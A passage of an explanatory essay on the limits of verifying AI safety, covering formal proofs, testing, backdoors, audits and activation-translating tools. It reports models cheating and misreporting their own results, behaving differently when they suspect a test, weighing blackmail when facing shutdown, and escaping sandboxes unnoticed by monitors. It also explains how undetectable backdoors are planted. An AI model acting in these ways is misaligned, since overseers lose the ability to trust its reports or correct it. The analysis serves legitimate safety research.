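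Checking all texts up to a certain length isn't practical either. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), a verifier that can only run the model and observe its outputs would have to try all of them in the worst case. Practical verification has to use the model's internals and a set of inputs with a simple description.

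The sentence classifiers in the competition are less like chatbots than they seem. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers only the tiny network that classifies the list. It doesn't cover a paraphrase whose numbers fall outside the range being checked. Even within these limits, 662 of the 1,080 properties were false.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) worked on GPT-2 itself. They tried to certify that an attention head, one of the parallel parts of an attention layer, keeps its focus on the same word when the numbers that represent the words change slightly. Earlier researchers had described two of the heads as having the same role, spotting repeated names. With changes of up to 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues could certify one of these heads for all 60 test sentences and the other for only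 one sentence. At 0.002, they could certify neither.

This is a useful finding about how the model works, but it falls far short of a safety guarantee. The researchers estimate that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 go only 3 to 7% of the way to the nearest other word, so the certified region contains no other sentence. Beyond the first layer, the bounds also rely partly on sampling, so they are not strictly proofs.

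### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

General-purpose verifiers don't use knowledge of how a network solves its task. Someone who has that knowledge can sometimes write a much shorter proof. Suppose a small model takes four numbers between 0 and 63 and has to return the largest. Running it on all 16.8 million inputs shows exactly how often it is right. Now suppose a researcher finds that the model's attention picks out the largest number and another part then copies that number to the output. A proof can check these two steps separately, with a few thousand checks instead of millions of runs. The first step requires checking how much more attention the larger number gets in each of the 4,096 pairs, and the second requires checking whether the model copies each of the 64 numbers correctly.

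Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on one-layer models for tasks of this kind. The better they understood the model, the shorter they could make the proof. They could also use the proofs to test their explanation of the model, because a wrong or incomplete explanation led to a weaker bound on the model's accuracy.

The main obstacle was structureless errors, the small leftover effects that no explanation covers. A hundred leftover terms of size 0.1 with random signs usually add up to about 1, but if the signs are unknown, a proof has to allow for 10. These allowances accumulate from one part of the model to the next until the bound is too weak to be useful. The bound is also on average accuracy, so a model that misbehaves on one input in a million could still have an excellent bound.

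Later work has valued the method more as a test of explanations than as a source of guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two follow-up studies and recommends the method for judging any explanation of how a model produces its output. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a general verifier for a similar purpose. Researchers often replace part of a model with a simpler stand-in that is easier to read. The paper uses CORA, one of the competition's tools, to measure how far such a stand-in can depart from the original part of GPT-2 over a region based on real text. The stand-ins were far less faithful for the deep layers. Nobody has yet used an explanation to prove a safety property of a model that people talk to.

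### Two limits that faster computers would not remove

Better tools and hardware make the computation faster, as they did for ACAS Xu. Two other limits would remain even with unlimited computing power.

One is the specification. A proof that a chatbot N is harmless would need to establish

for every input x, Harmless(x, N(x))

and nobody can write down the definition of Harmless. Property 3 needs five ranges and a comparison of scores. Whether an answer about chemistry is harmful depends on who is asking, what they already know and what they do next. Honesty is no easier, because a definition would have to compare what the model writes with what it "believes", and nobody has a precise definition of that either.

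Developers can use a second network to define what counts as harmful, as they do with the classifiers that screen requests to chatbots. *Beyond Red-Teaming* formally analyzes such classifiers. A proof that a chatbot only gives answers its classifier accepts would not rule out any harmful answer that the classifier misses.

Narrow properties are easier to state but leave much of a network's behavior unchecked. A network that always advised "strong left" would satisfy properties 3 and 4. A proof for one region of inputs also wouldn't rule out a backdoor triggered by inputs outside that region.

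The other limit is that a model of the world can differ from the world. Katz and colleagues proved facts about the network's scores, but they left for future work a proof that aircraft following its advice will avoid each other. Proving that would require equations for how fast an aircraft turns, how soon it follows the advice, what the other aircraft does and how wrong the sensors can be. The theorem would be about these equations, and only measurements could show whether real aircraft obey them.

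### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

The main proposal for dealing with these limits is Guaranteed Safe AI, which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate may give a probability instead of certainty, for example that the chance of an unacceptable effect is below one in a million.

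An untrusted AI can propose a plan or a small controller, and the verifier can check the proposal before anyone acts on it, so the verifier need not analyse a huge network. This arrangement works for AI-written software, and it avoids much of the computation. The specification and the world model are still needed, but they become documents that people can read and criticise. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a world model may be wrong, and they suggest monitoring its predictions during use and switching to a safe fallback when those predictions fail.

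Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such plans promise too much. Proofs apply to symbols, he points out, so a guarantee about the physical world can only be as good as the model it relies on. For the threats that worry people most, such as an engineered pandemic, the model would have to cover human biology and behaviour in far more detail than anyone can achieve. Even a perfect model would need accurate measurements of the starting conditions. Dickson also doubts that AI will help enough, or soon enough, to change this.

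That last doubt now looks too pessimistic about proofs but roughly right about world models. AI has made it much easier to prove things about software, but a proof system can't discover how a virus spreads. Dickson's main objection is convincing for a general-purpose assistant, whose actions can affect almost anything. It is much weaker for a system with a narrow task, such as an aircraft controller, because people's lives already depend on engineers' models of how aircraft move.

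The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities that came out of a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, treats verification of AI systems as a research problem. That still seems right for general-purpose models, but parts of the approach are ready to use for narrow systems.

### Do incompleteness theorems rule this out?

Hasan (2026) raises a more radical objection in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, arguing that such guarantees are mathematically impossible. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, since a program that prints them usually has to be about as long as the list of results.

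Hasan encodes one interaction with an AI, meaning the input, the output and the policy, as a string x. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. The theorem is that for any fixed, sound proof system there is a limit beyond which it can't prove any statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n

The proof goes like this:

1. Suppose the system can prove such a statement for some very large n.
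2. Write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order, stops at the first one that proves a statement of this form for this n, and prints the x in it.
3. The program only has to contain the rules of the proof system and the number n, so its length is a constant plus roughly the number of digits in n.
4. For large n, this is much less than n. A program shorter than n therefore prints x, although the system has proved that K(x) is greater than n. A sound system can't prove something false, so no such proof exists.

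This argument is correct, but it has nothing to do with safety. Gregory Chaitin had shown in 1974 that the second half, K(x) > n, is unprovable for large n, so joining it to any other statement, even "2 + 2 = 4", gives an unprovable combination.

Hasan concludes from this theorem that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant interaction above a given complexity, but this does not follow. Suppose the policy is met whenever the last digit of x is 0. Half of all strings comply, which satisfies Hasan's assumption that compliant cases are plentiful, and many of them are extremely complex. A verifier can still certify them all by checking the last digit. Similarly, a person can check that a car kept 50 metres from the car in front without being able to compress the video from its cameras.

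Hasan's remedy is to attach a proof of compliance to each output, which is proof-carrying code applied to single outputs. This makes sense, but it conflicts with the conclusion, because if a proof system could not prove P(x), there would be no proof in that system to attach.

Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, does set a real limit on verification. It states that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour. Someone who had to certify arbitrary programs would therefore sometimes fail. But developers choose what to build, so they can discard any design they can't prove safe, even if it is safe, just as CompCert's validator rejects some correct translations. The theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, and both CompCert and seL4 have such proofs.

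Rice's theorem doesn't apply to the ACAS Xu networks, because they have a fixed number of units and no loops. Katz and colleagues proved that their method, given exact arithmetic and enough time, always reaches the right answer for properties like these.

Developers can also design a network so that it is easier to verify. In *Spec2Weights* (2026), a language model writes a network from a specification, and the aim is to certify the result. More commonly, developers train a network in a way that keeps its bounds tight, but so far this has made networks much less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained to withstand changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 in every pixel. One of the best labelled 57% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with well over 90% for standard classifiers on the same task. The verifier could prove the label stable for only 35%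 of the images.

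## Hidden behaviour that tests and weight inspection can miss

Nobody can write a complete specification of a harmless chatbot, so developers mostly rely on tests. They give a model thousands of requests, and people or programs judge the answers. We can partly calculate how much a clean result shows.

### What ten thousand passed tests prove

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of requests. The probability that n independent tests show no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for altered training steps that escape a random replay. For small p this is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So if n tests find no failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that

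p < 3/n

The 95% means that if the true rate were 3/n or more, the tests would have found a failure at least 95% of the time.

If a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 0.03%, or three failures in 10,000 requests. That may be good enough for a small business, but a service that answers 100 million requests a day could still fail 30,000 times a day. Showing that it fails less than once in a million requests would take about 3 million tests without a failure.

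Tests can miss a backdoor that only one particular input triggers. Thompson's altered `login` accepted the password `codenih`, which is one of about 8 billion strings of seven lower-case letters. Ten thousand random strings of this kind would have about a 1 in 800,000 chance of including it. A fast computer could still try all 8 billion, but if the trigger were 20 random letters, trying every possibility would take about 630 billion years at a billion tests a second.

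The formula is still correct in such a case, because the failure rate is far below 0.03% for people who type passwords at random. But an attacker who knows the trigger can make the system fail 100% of the time.

The limit of 3/n rests on two premises. The first is that testers draw their requests from the same mix that the system will later receive. This fails when an attacker chooses the input or when honest users start doing something new with the system. The second is that the system behaves the same way under test as in use, which was not true of Volkswagen's engine software.

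### When a model suspects a test

Language models now often recognise when they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as its developers intend.

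A suspicion like this sometimes seems to change what a model does, though it doesn't have to. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment that added one sentence to a task on which models tend to cheat: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2, the general-release version of the same model, cheated in 34% of attempts without the sentence and in 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% without the sentence to 53% with it. Testing Fable 5.2 only with the sentence would underestimate how often it cheats on this task without it by a factor of almost five.

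That was a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative, but some further observations point the same way. On a set of tasks built to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for the next best model. It looked so honest that peralice first suspected grading errors. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. It also exploited known flaws in the grader of an ordinary programming task.

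Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents working on long tasks respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six models did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated aim was correct or false. For example, an agent that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might continue despite a warning. This could also explain peralice's result, since the added sentence revealed both that the task was a benchmark and what it measured.

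Other evidence is mixed on whether a model's remarks about being tested change its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which inserting such remarks into the reasoning of open models had little effect on their answers. In other experiments, such remarks made a model refuse more requests or take fewer covert actions. The paper also cites a study in which researchers trained models on documents about how evaluations work, and the models then scored as safer without ever mentioning a test.

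Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it might be in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) suggests that such counts may be unreliable. It describes a model that reveals its awareness of a test by adding type hints, which are notes in a program about what kind of value a variable holds. When the hints appear but the reasoning never mentions a test, researchers have found a case that counting would miss.

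*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. That decision seems right. If a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, a low failure rate in the test is weak evidence of how it will behave in use, and running more tests of the same kind doesn't help.

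Monitoring real use helps more because it examines actual requests, not test cases that may not resemble them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. But monitoring finds a fault only after it has occurred, so it can't reveal a backdoor that no one has triggered.

### A backdoor locked with a signature

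A system can also hide behaviour from testers without recognising a test. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved this with tools from cryptography. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on applications it has kept back. The company wants to secretly sell applicants a way to get approved by changing a few unimportant digits in their applications.

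The lock on this backdoor is a *digital signature*, the same device that vendors use to sign their binaries. Whoever holds a secret key can calculate a signature for any message. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but nobody can produce a valid one without the secret key. The company divides each application into a main part m and some digits z that hardly matter, and wraps the honest classifier like this:

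```
if z is a valid signature of m:  approve
otherwise:                       answer as the honest classifier would
```

In an ordinary application, z is arbitrary and practically never a valid signature, so the altered classifier agrees with the unaltered one on everything the bank will try. The company uses its secret key to calculate a valid z for a paying applicant.

There may be a faster way to find a trigger of 20 random letters than trying every combination. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if secure signatures are possible, someone can add to any classifier a backdoor that no efficient test limited to submitting inputs and looking at outputs will reveal. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Any input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ contains a valid signature, so a tester who could efficiently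 find such an input without the secret key could also efficiently forge signatures, which is impossible if the signature scheme is secure.

Seeing many applications that triggered the backdoor doesn't help anyone make a new one, because each signature fits only its own message. The bank also can't count on removing the backdoor by training the classifier a little more. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer and at a similar size, so that further training of the usual kind doesn't change it at all.

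Someone who reads the classifier, however, can see that it checks signatures, because the construction doesn't try to hide this. A loan classifier has no reason to check signatures, so the reader can reject it even though they still can't find an application that triggers the backdoor. Some signature checks fit into a network of about four layers, where they would be harder to recognise, but there is no proof that a reader would miss them.

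### When the weights look clean

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for certain simple networks, even someone with every weight and all the training data can't efficiently tell a backdoored network from a clean one.

The main example is a method called random Fourier features. The network computes

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

Here x is the input, a list of numbers, and gᵢ·x is the sum of the products of matching entries in x and another list, gᵢ. The lists gᵢ and the numbers bᵢ are random and stay fixed during training, which sets only the weights wᵢ.

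A dishonest trainer follows this recipe exactly, with the right data, and cheats only when drawing the random lists. The trainer picks a secret list k and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k comes out very close to a whole number plus a half, such as 0.5, −2.5 or 7.5. To trigger the backdoor, the trainer adds k to the input. This adds half a turn to the angle in every cosine, plus some full turns that make no difference, and half a turn reverses a cosine's sign:

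cos(θ + π) = −cos θ

Whatever weights training produced, every term in the sum changes sign, so the total does too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

If k were (0.5, 0), the first entry of every gᵢ would be close to an odd whole number, which would be easy to notice, so the trainer spreads k over many entries. Plotted as points, the lists gᵢ lie in thin parallel layers that cryptographers call Gaussian pancakes. The layers are obvious from the right angle, but from almost any other angle they blur into the round cloud that ordinary random numbers form. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the right angle when there are enough dimensions.

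*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) describes building this backdoor with two ordinary Python libraries. The backdoored classifier took 64 numbers as input and had 1,200 cosines. It was right 68.8% of the time on ordinary inputs, compared with 68.4% for a clean classifier. Adding the secret key reversed 87% of the backdoored classifier's answers at first, and more than 99% after the researchers changed one setting. A random fake key did no better than chance. Six statistical tests on the weights and outputs found no significant difference from a clean classifier.

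The experiment shows that planting the backdoor takes no special skill in cryptography. The experiment is weak evidence that nobody could find the backdoor, because six standard tests are much less thorough than a determined search. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that their sizes, of at most 128 inputs, have not been shown to be large enough for the theory to offer protection.

A backdoor may also lie outside the weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) surveys attacks on a network's architecture. An attacker can add a side branch that does nothing until it meets a certain pattern and then overrides the output. In one cited experiment, researchers reset all the weights and retrained the network on clean data. The attack still worked 96.2% of the time, while a backdoor stored in the weights worked less than 2% of the time. People can read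 an architecture, but in a user study only 37% of professional reviewers noticed the extra branch.

### What the theorems assume and leave open

The backdoor theorems depend on unproved assumptions. The signature backdoor requires the existence of *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The cosine backdoor requires Continuous Learning With Errors, the search for pancakes described above, to be hard. Other researchers have proved that an efficient solution to this problem would also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the newest encryption relies on those lattice problems being hard. A similar backdoor for neural networks with a single layer of random ReLUs requires that it be hard to find a tightly connected group of points hidden in a random network.

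Results from late 2026 have made assumptions of this kind look less safe. In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time. One-way functions can survive this because they require only that no attack runs in polynomial time, and an algorithm can be faster than exponential time but still much slower than polynomial time. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to recent findings about weaknesses in cryptography. They see no immediate threat to the public, but it is not clear whether the findings concern lattices. Neither event is a published refutation of what Goldwasser and colleagues assume. In September, Collins and colleagues still called the hardness of the pancake problem a conjecture, and the later events give more reason to treat it as one.

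If the cryptographic assumptions failed, that would be little comfort, because secure digital signatures also require one-way functions. Without such functions, a signature on a binary would not prove who signed it.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible, which is right in the sense that no efficient detector catches every backdoor. It doesn't follow that typical backdoors are undetectable, that any existing model contains one, or that honest training produces them. The result about full access to the weights covers networks with one layer of random numbers that stay fixed during training. Developers of language models train every layer, and nobody has shown that this type of backdoor would survive such training.

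The cosine backdoor is also easier to detect when it is used than by inspecting the weights. The attacker adds the same key k to each input they alter, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can work out k and use it. Collins and colleagues suggest that logs of inputs might reveal the repeated pattern.

A trainer can plant a backdoor through the choice of random numbers, without tampering with the data or the training code. An auditor who repeats the run with the same random numbers then gets a perfect match, backdoor included. Goldwasser and colleagues propose that the customer supply the random numbers, or that the trainer prove that they are genuine. Open-1B comes close to meeting this requirement because its initial weights follow from the seed 42, and a trainer who can choose only a two-digit seed has almost no control over the millions of numbers it produces. The auditor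 still has to trust the program that turns the seed into random numbers, which for Open-1B is part of RepOps.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

It may still be possible to remove a backdoor that nobody can find. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

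A defender can avoid asking a question that an attacker may have prepared by working out its answer from the model's answers to random other questions. Suppose the correct answers follow the rule 2x + 1, and a backdoored model is right almost everywhere but returns 100 when x is 7. To get the answer for 7, the defender queries the model at two random points, say 2 and 4. The model returns 5 and 9, and the straight line through (2, 5) and (4, 9) gives the correct answer, 15, at x = 7. The defender repeats this with other random points and takes the median result, in case one of them was wrong.

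Random testing is more useful here than it was against a backdoor. If 10,000 random tests showed no error, we can be 95% confident that the model is wrong on at most 0.03% of random points. It is then right on both points of a random pair at least 99.94% of the time. The attacker can choose the input that the bank wants classified but cannot influence which points the defender draws, so a guarantee about average inputs becomes a guarantee about every input.

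With many input numbers, the defender has to choose the two points on a line through the real input so that each point, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input. Small errors grow along the line, so in the basic version for 100 input numbers, the model's ordinary answers have to be accurate to within 0.0005 for the cleaned answer to be accurate to within 1. The number of questions doesn't increase with the number of inputs. This matters because the defender could otherwise just train a new model. Goldwasser and colleagues have similar methods for polynomial rules and for another class of rules that includes small decision trees.

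The method depends on knowing roughly what form the correct answers take, for example that they follow a nearly linear rule. Its only assumption about the attacker's model is its average accuracy, which the defender can test. The paper opens with a tax authority that bought a fraud detector, but nothing suggests that tax fraud follows a nearly linear rule. For a chatbot, it isn't even clear what a straight line between two questions would be. The paper describes its evidence as preliminary.

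A simpler defence, which applies to more kinds of model, is to run the model on several copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and average the answers. The noise hides small, precise changes to the input, such as a signature. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues found that this works if the noise is clearly larger than the change that triggers the backdoor. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can design a backdoor that is triggered by a larger change. The 2024 paper adds that an attacker can also corrupt the answers to all inputs near a chosen one, so that averaging still gives the wrong answer.

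### Auditors against a planted aim

These theorems describe an attacker who hides a backdoor as well as is mathematically possible. Auditors of language models have so far practised on easier targets. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues set up a game in which one side trained models with a concealed aim and other teams, with different kinds of access, had to discover it.

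According to Lamerton and Roger, asking the model directly never revealed its hidden aim under realistic conditions, but analysing its activations could. The analysis used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that splits the activations into many separate signals, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers look at which texts activate a signal and try to work out what it represents.

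The result is encouraging about inspection, but auditors in a game know that there is something to find. In a real audit they will usually find nothing, and nobody has a formula like 3/n for calculating, from an unsuccessful search through a model's activations, a limit on what could be hidden there.

Lamerton and Roger also describe work on *sleeper agents*, language models that researchers had deliberately trained to have backdoors. The backdoors survived safety training, and training against the bad behaviour sometimes taught the model to hide it better. A linear probe still detected them, although it is a very simple tool that adds up the model's activations with fixed weights and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. It is an open question whether a probe would also work on a model trained to evade it.

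Lamerton and Roger suggest that methods like this might also work on their own models, which have narrow hidden loyalties. Audits of those models from the outside did poorly, while checks of the training data did better.

### What to inspect

Inspection can sometimes find the mechanism behind a bad behaviour, such as a signature check in a loan classifier or a side branch in an architecture, without the triggering input that a tester would need.

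Inspection can also help when a model recognises tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for AI companies, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals for this reason. Apollo has an interest in such access, but the argument is sound. Without access, an evaluator who suspects that a model is behaving differently because it is being tested has few ways to find out. Even with access, the evaluator has to identify the right activations, and an adjustment that changes the model's behaviour doesn't prove that the new behaviour is the real one.

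When someone has planted a behaviour through the training data and its trigger is rare, access to that data matters more than testing or inspection. Testers would have to guess the trigger, and inspectors would have to find its effect among billions of weights, but the poisoned documents contain the trigger in full. As few as 250 such documents may be enough to plant the behaviour, so they are hard to find, but an auditor can search the text for strange repeated phrases without knowing what they do. A single test can then show whether the model reacts to a suspicious phrase.

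Inspecting the training data helps much less when the harmful examples look innocent, as the number lists did in the owl experiments. It doesn't help at all if the trainer tampers with the random numbers, the architecture or the finished weights. An auditor who relies on the data therefore also needs a replay of the training run, using random numbers the trainer couldn't choose, to establish that this data produced these weights.

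## Translating a model's internal state into English

Even with a sparse autoencoder, auditors have to work out what each signal in a model's activations represents. In May 2026 Anthropic published a tool that describes activations in ordinary English. This makes inspection much easier, but it means auditors rely on a translation of the activations.

### Reasoning that models no longer write down

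Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers often have a second model read this text for signs of trouble. The method works only as long as models do their difficult thinking in writing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracks the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI agent and finds that many are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. AISI, where the researchers work, reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

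A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), states that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't measure how often models do this without being told.

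Watching only a model's actions is not a safe substitute for translating its internal state. In the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor with access only to its actions. For earlier models, the figure was below 15%. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off.

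### From numbers to text and back

Anthropic's tool is a *natural language autoencoder*. An autoencoder squeezes its input into a smaller form and then rebuilds the input from that form. Here the smaller form is a text of fewer than 500 tokens. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use three models:

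1. The *target* is the model under inspection. It reads a text, and the researchers record its activation at one token, usually in a layer about two thirds of the way through the network.
2. The *verbalizer* receives this activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it, called an explanation.
3. The *reconstructor* receives only the explanation and produces a list of numbers as long as the original activation.

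Training updates the verbalizer and the reconstructor but not the target model. It adjusts the reconstructor's weights to bring the rebuilt activation closer to the original, and it rewards the verbalizer for explanations that allow a closer reconstruction.

To measure success, the researchers use the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h is an activation, ĥ is the rebuilt version and h̄ is the average of all activations. A reconstructor that always returned the average, whatever the text, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average squared distance from h is 1 to h̄ and 0.3 to ĥ, the score is 0.7.

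Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report scores of 0.6 to 0.8. These scores are easy to overestimate because the formula uses squares. At 0.8, the typical error is still √0.2, or 45%, of an activation's typical distance from the mean, and at 0.6 it is 63%.

Both translators start as copies of the target model. Without further training, a copy writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, because it was never trained on such input. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read pieces of text and describe what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. They first trained both translators on these descriptions, which brought the score to 0.3 or 0.4. In the main training, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from ordinary language.

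### Editing an explanation to change a rhyme

One experiment asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written anything more, the explanation already mentioned a rabbit. To find out whether this had anything to do with the next line, the researchers edited the explanation. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two results is a direction Δ, which they added to the model's activation h at the end of the line:

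h → h + α|h|·Δ/|Δ|

The number α sets the strength of the change. In one example, the second line now ended in "ferocious mouse" instead of "starving rabbit". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The layer may have been wrong for this purpose. With the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, the researchers used the layer where earlier work had located the planning of rhymes, and replacing the whole activation there consistently produced "mouse".

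The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit may simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The operator's instructions offered Opus 4.6 a reward for even numbers, but the user asked for an odd number. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and added the resulting difference to the activations. Opus 4.6 gave odd numbers much more often, although neither word refers to a number.

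This is the better evidence that explanations can capture something the model uses, but it comes from an artificial setting. The model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

### Answers in Russian and a fault in the training data

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the explanations of the model's internal state referred to Russian long before the answer began, even before the user mentioned vodka. Five conversations in five languages showed the same pattern. The model seemed to treat each user as a non-native English speaker.

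This led the researchers to suspect that the training data contained foreign conversations in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the data and found examples. This is the most convincing use of the tool so far, because the researchers used the explanations only to decide where to look, and anyone with access to the data can check the conclusion without trusting the translation.

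### Unspoken suspicion and hidden aims

Counting a model's written remarks about tests misses any suspicion it doesn't write down. The autoencoder can help look for that suspicion. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, it did not blackmail him and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but the autoencoder's explanations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

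Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, where the model never voiced any suspicion. They also appeared on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations.

Because nobody can compare these figures with what the model actually "believed", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether they move in the expected direction. When they rewrote test questions to sound like ordinary requests, the signs became rarer or stayed at the same level. The signs became more common when they adjusted the activations towards the idea of a test, and less common when they adjusted them away from it. The measure also flagged two of 50 internal coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing tests.

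The percentages are useful for comparing tests, but they don't estimate how often the model suspects it is being tested. A run counts as suspicious if the explanation for any of 50 randomly chosen tokens refers to a test, so choosing 500 tokens could give a different figure. The tool also misses cases. In the blackmail test, it flagged fewer runs than the number in which the model wrote that it might be in a test, and even the explanations for tokens right beside such a remark didn't mention one.

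The researchers also tried the tool on the model from the 2025 auditing game. That model secretly exploits known biases of the systems that grade its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. An AI agent had to find this common cause of the model's dozens of odd habits. According to Anthropic, agents with the autoencoder succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts without seeing any training data. Agents without the autoencoder succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

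That is a clear improvement, though the agents still failed at least five times out of six. The result also depended on the layer, as an autoencoder trained on a later layer revealed individual habits but not their common cause. Agents that could search the documents from the model's first stage of training often found the cause almost immediately, and the autoencoder did not help them further.

### False details

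Explanations often contain invented details. Explanations of the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the text. An explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Longer training did not noticeably reduce these errors.

Claims about the general theme of a text are right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recur in the explanations for several nearby tokens are also more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read explanations for their themes, look for repeated claims and try to confirm anything important with another method.

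In one case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The researchers then traced which internal signals had contributed to the reply, and found one for numbers ending in 91 that was already active while the model read the question.

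These rules come from claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Claims about the model's reasoning can't be checked against an original, so nobody knows whether the rules work as well for them.

An *activation oracle* is a model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as which language a text is in. Researchers can ask it about what they want to know, but the oracle can use the question to guess the answer. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' trials, rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10%.

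The *Jacobian lens* is much simpler. It measures how small changes in an activation affect the model's output, averages this over many texts and uses the result to turn any activation into a list of related words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that discards noisy data and more reliably shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, though they present the work as preliminary. Because the lens applies one fixed linear formula per layer, it has little capacity to produce a made-up explanation. But its list of words doesn't show how the words are connected, so the lens is better suited to checking an explanation than to replacing one.

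### Could the translators share a private code?

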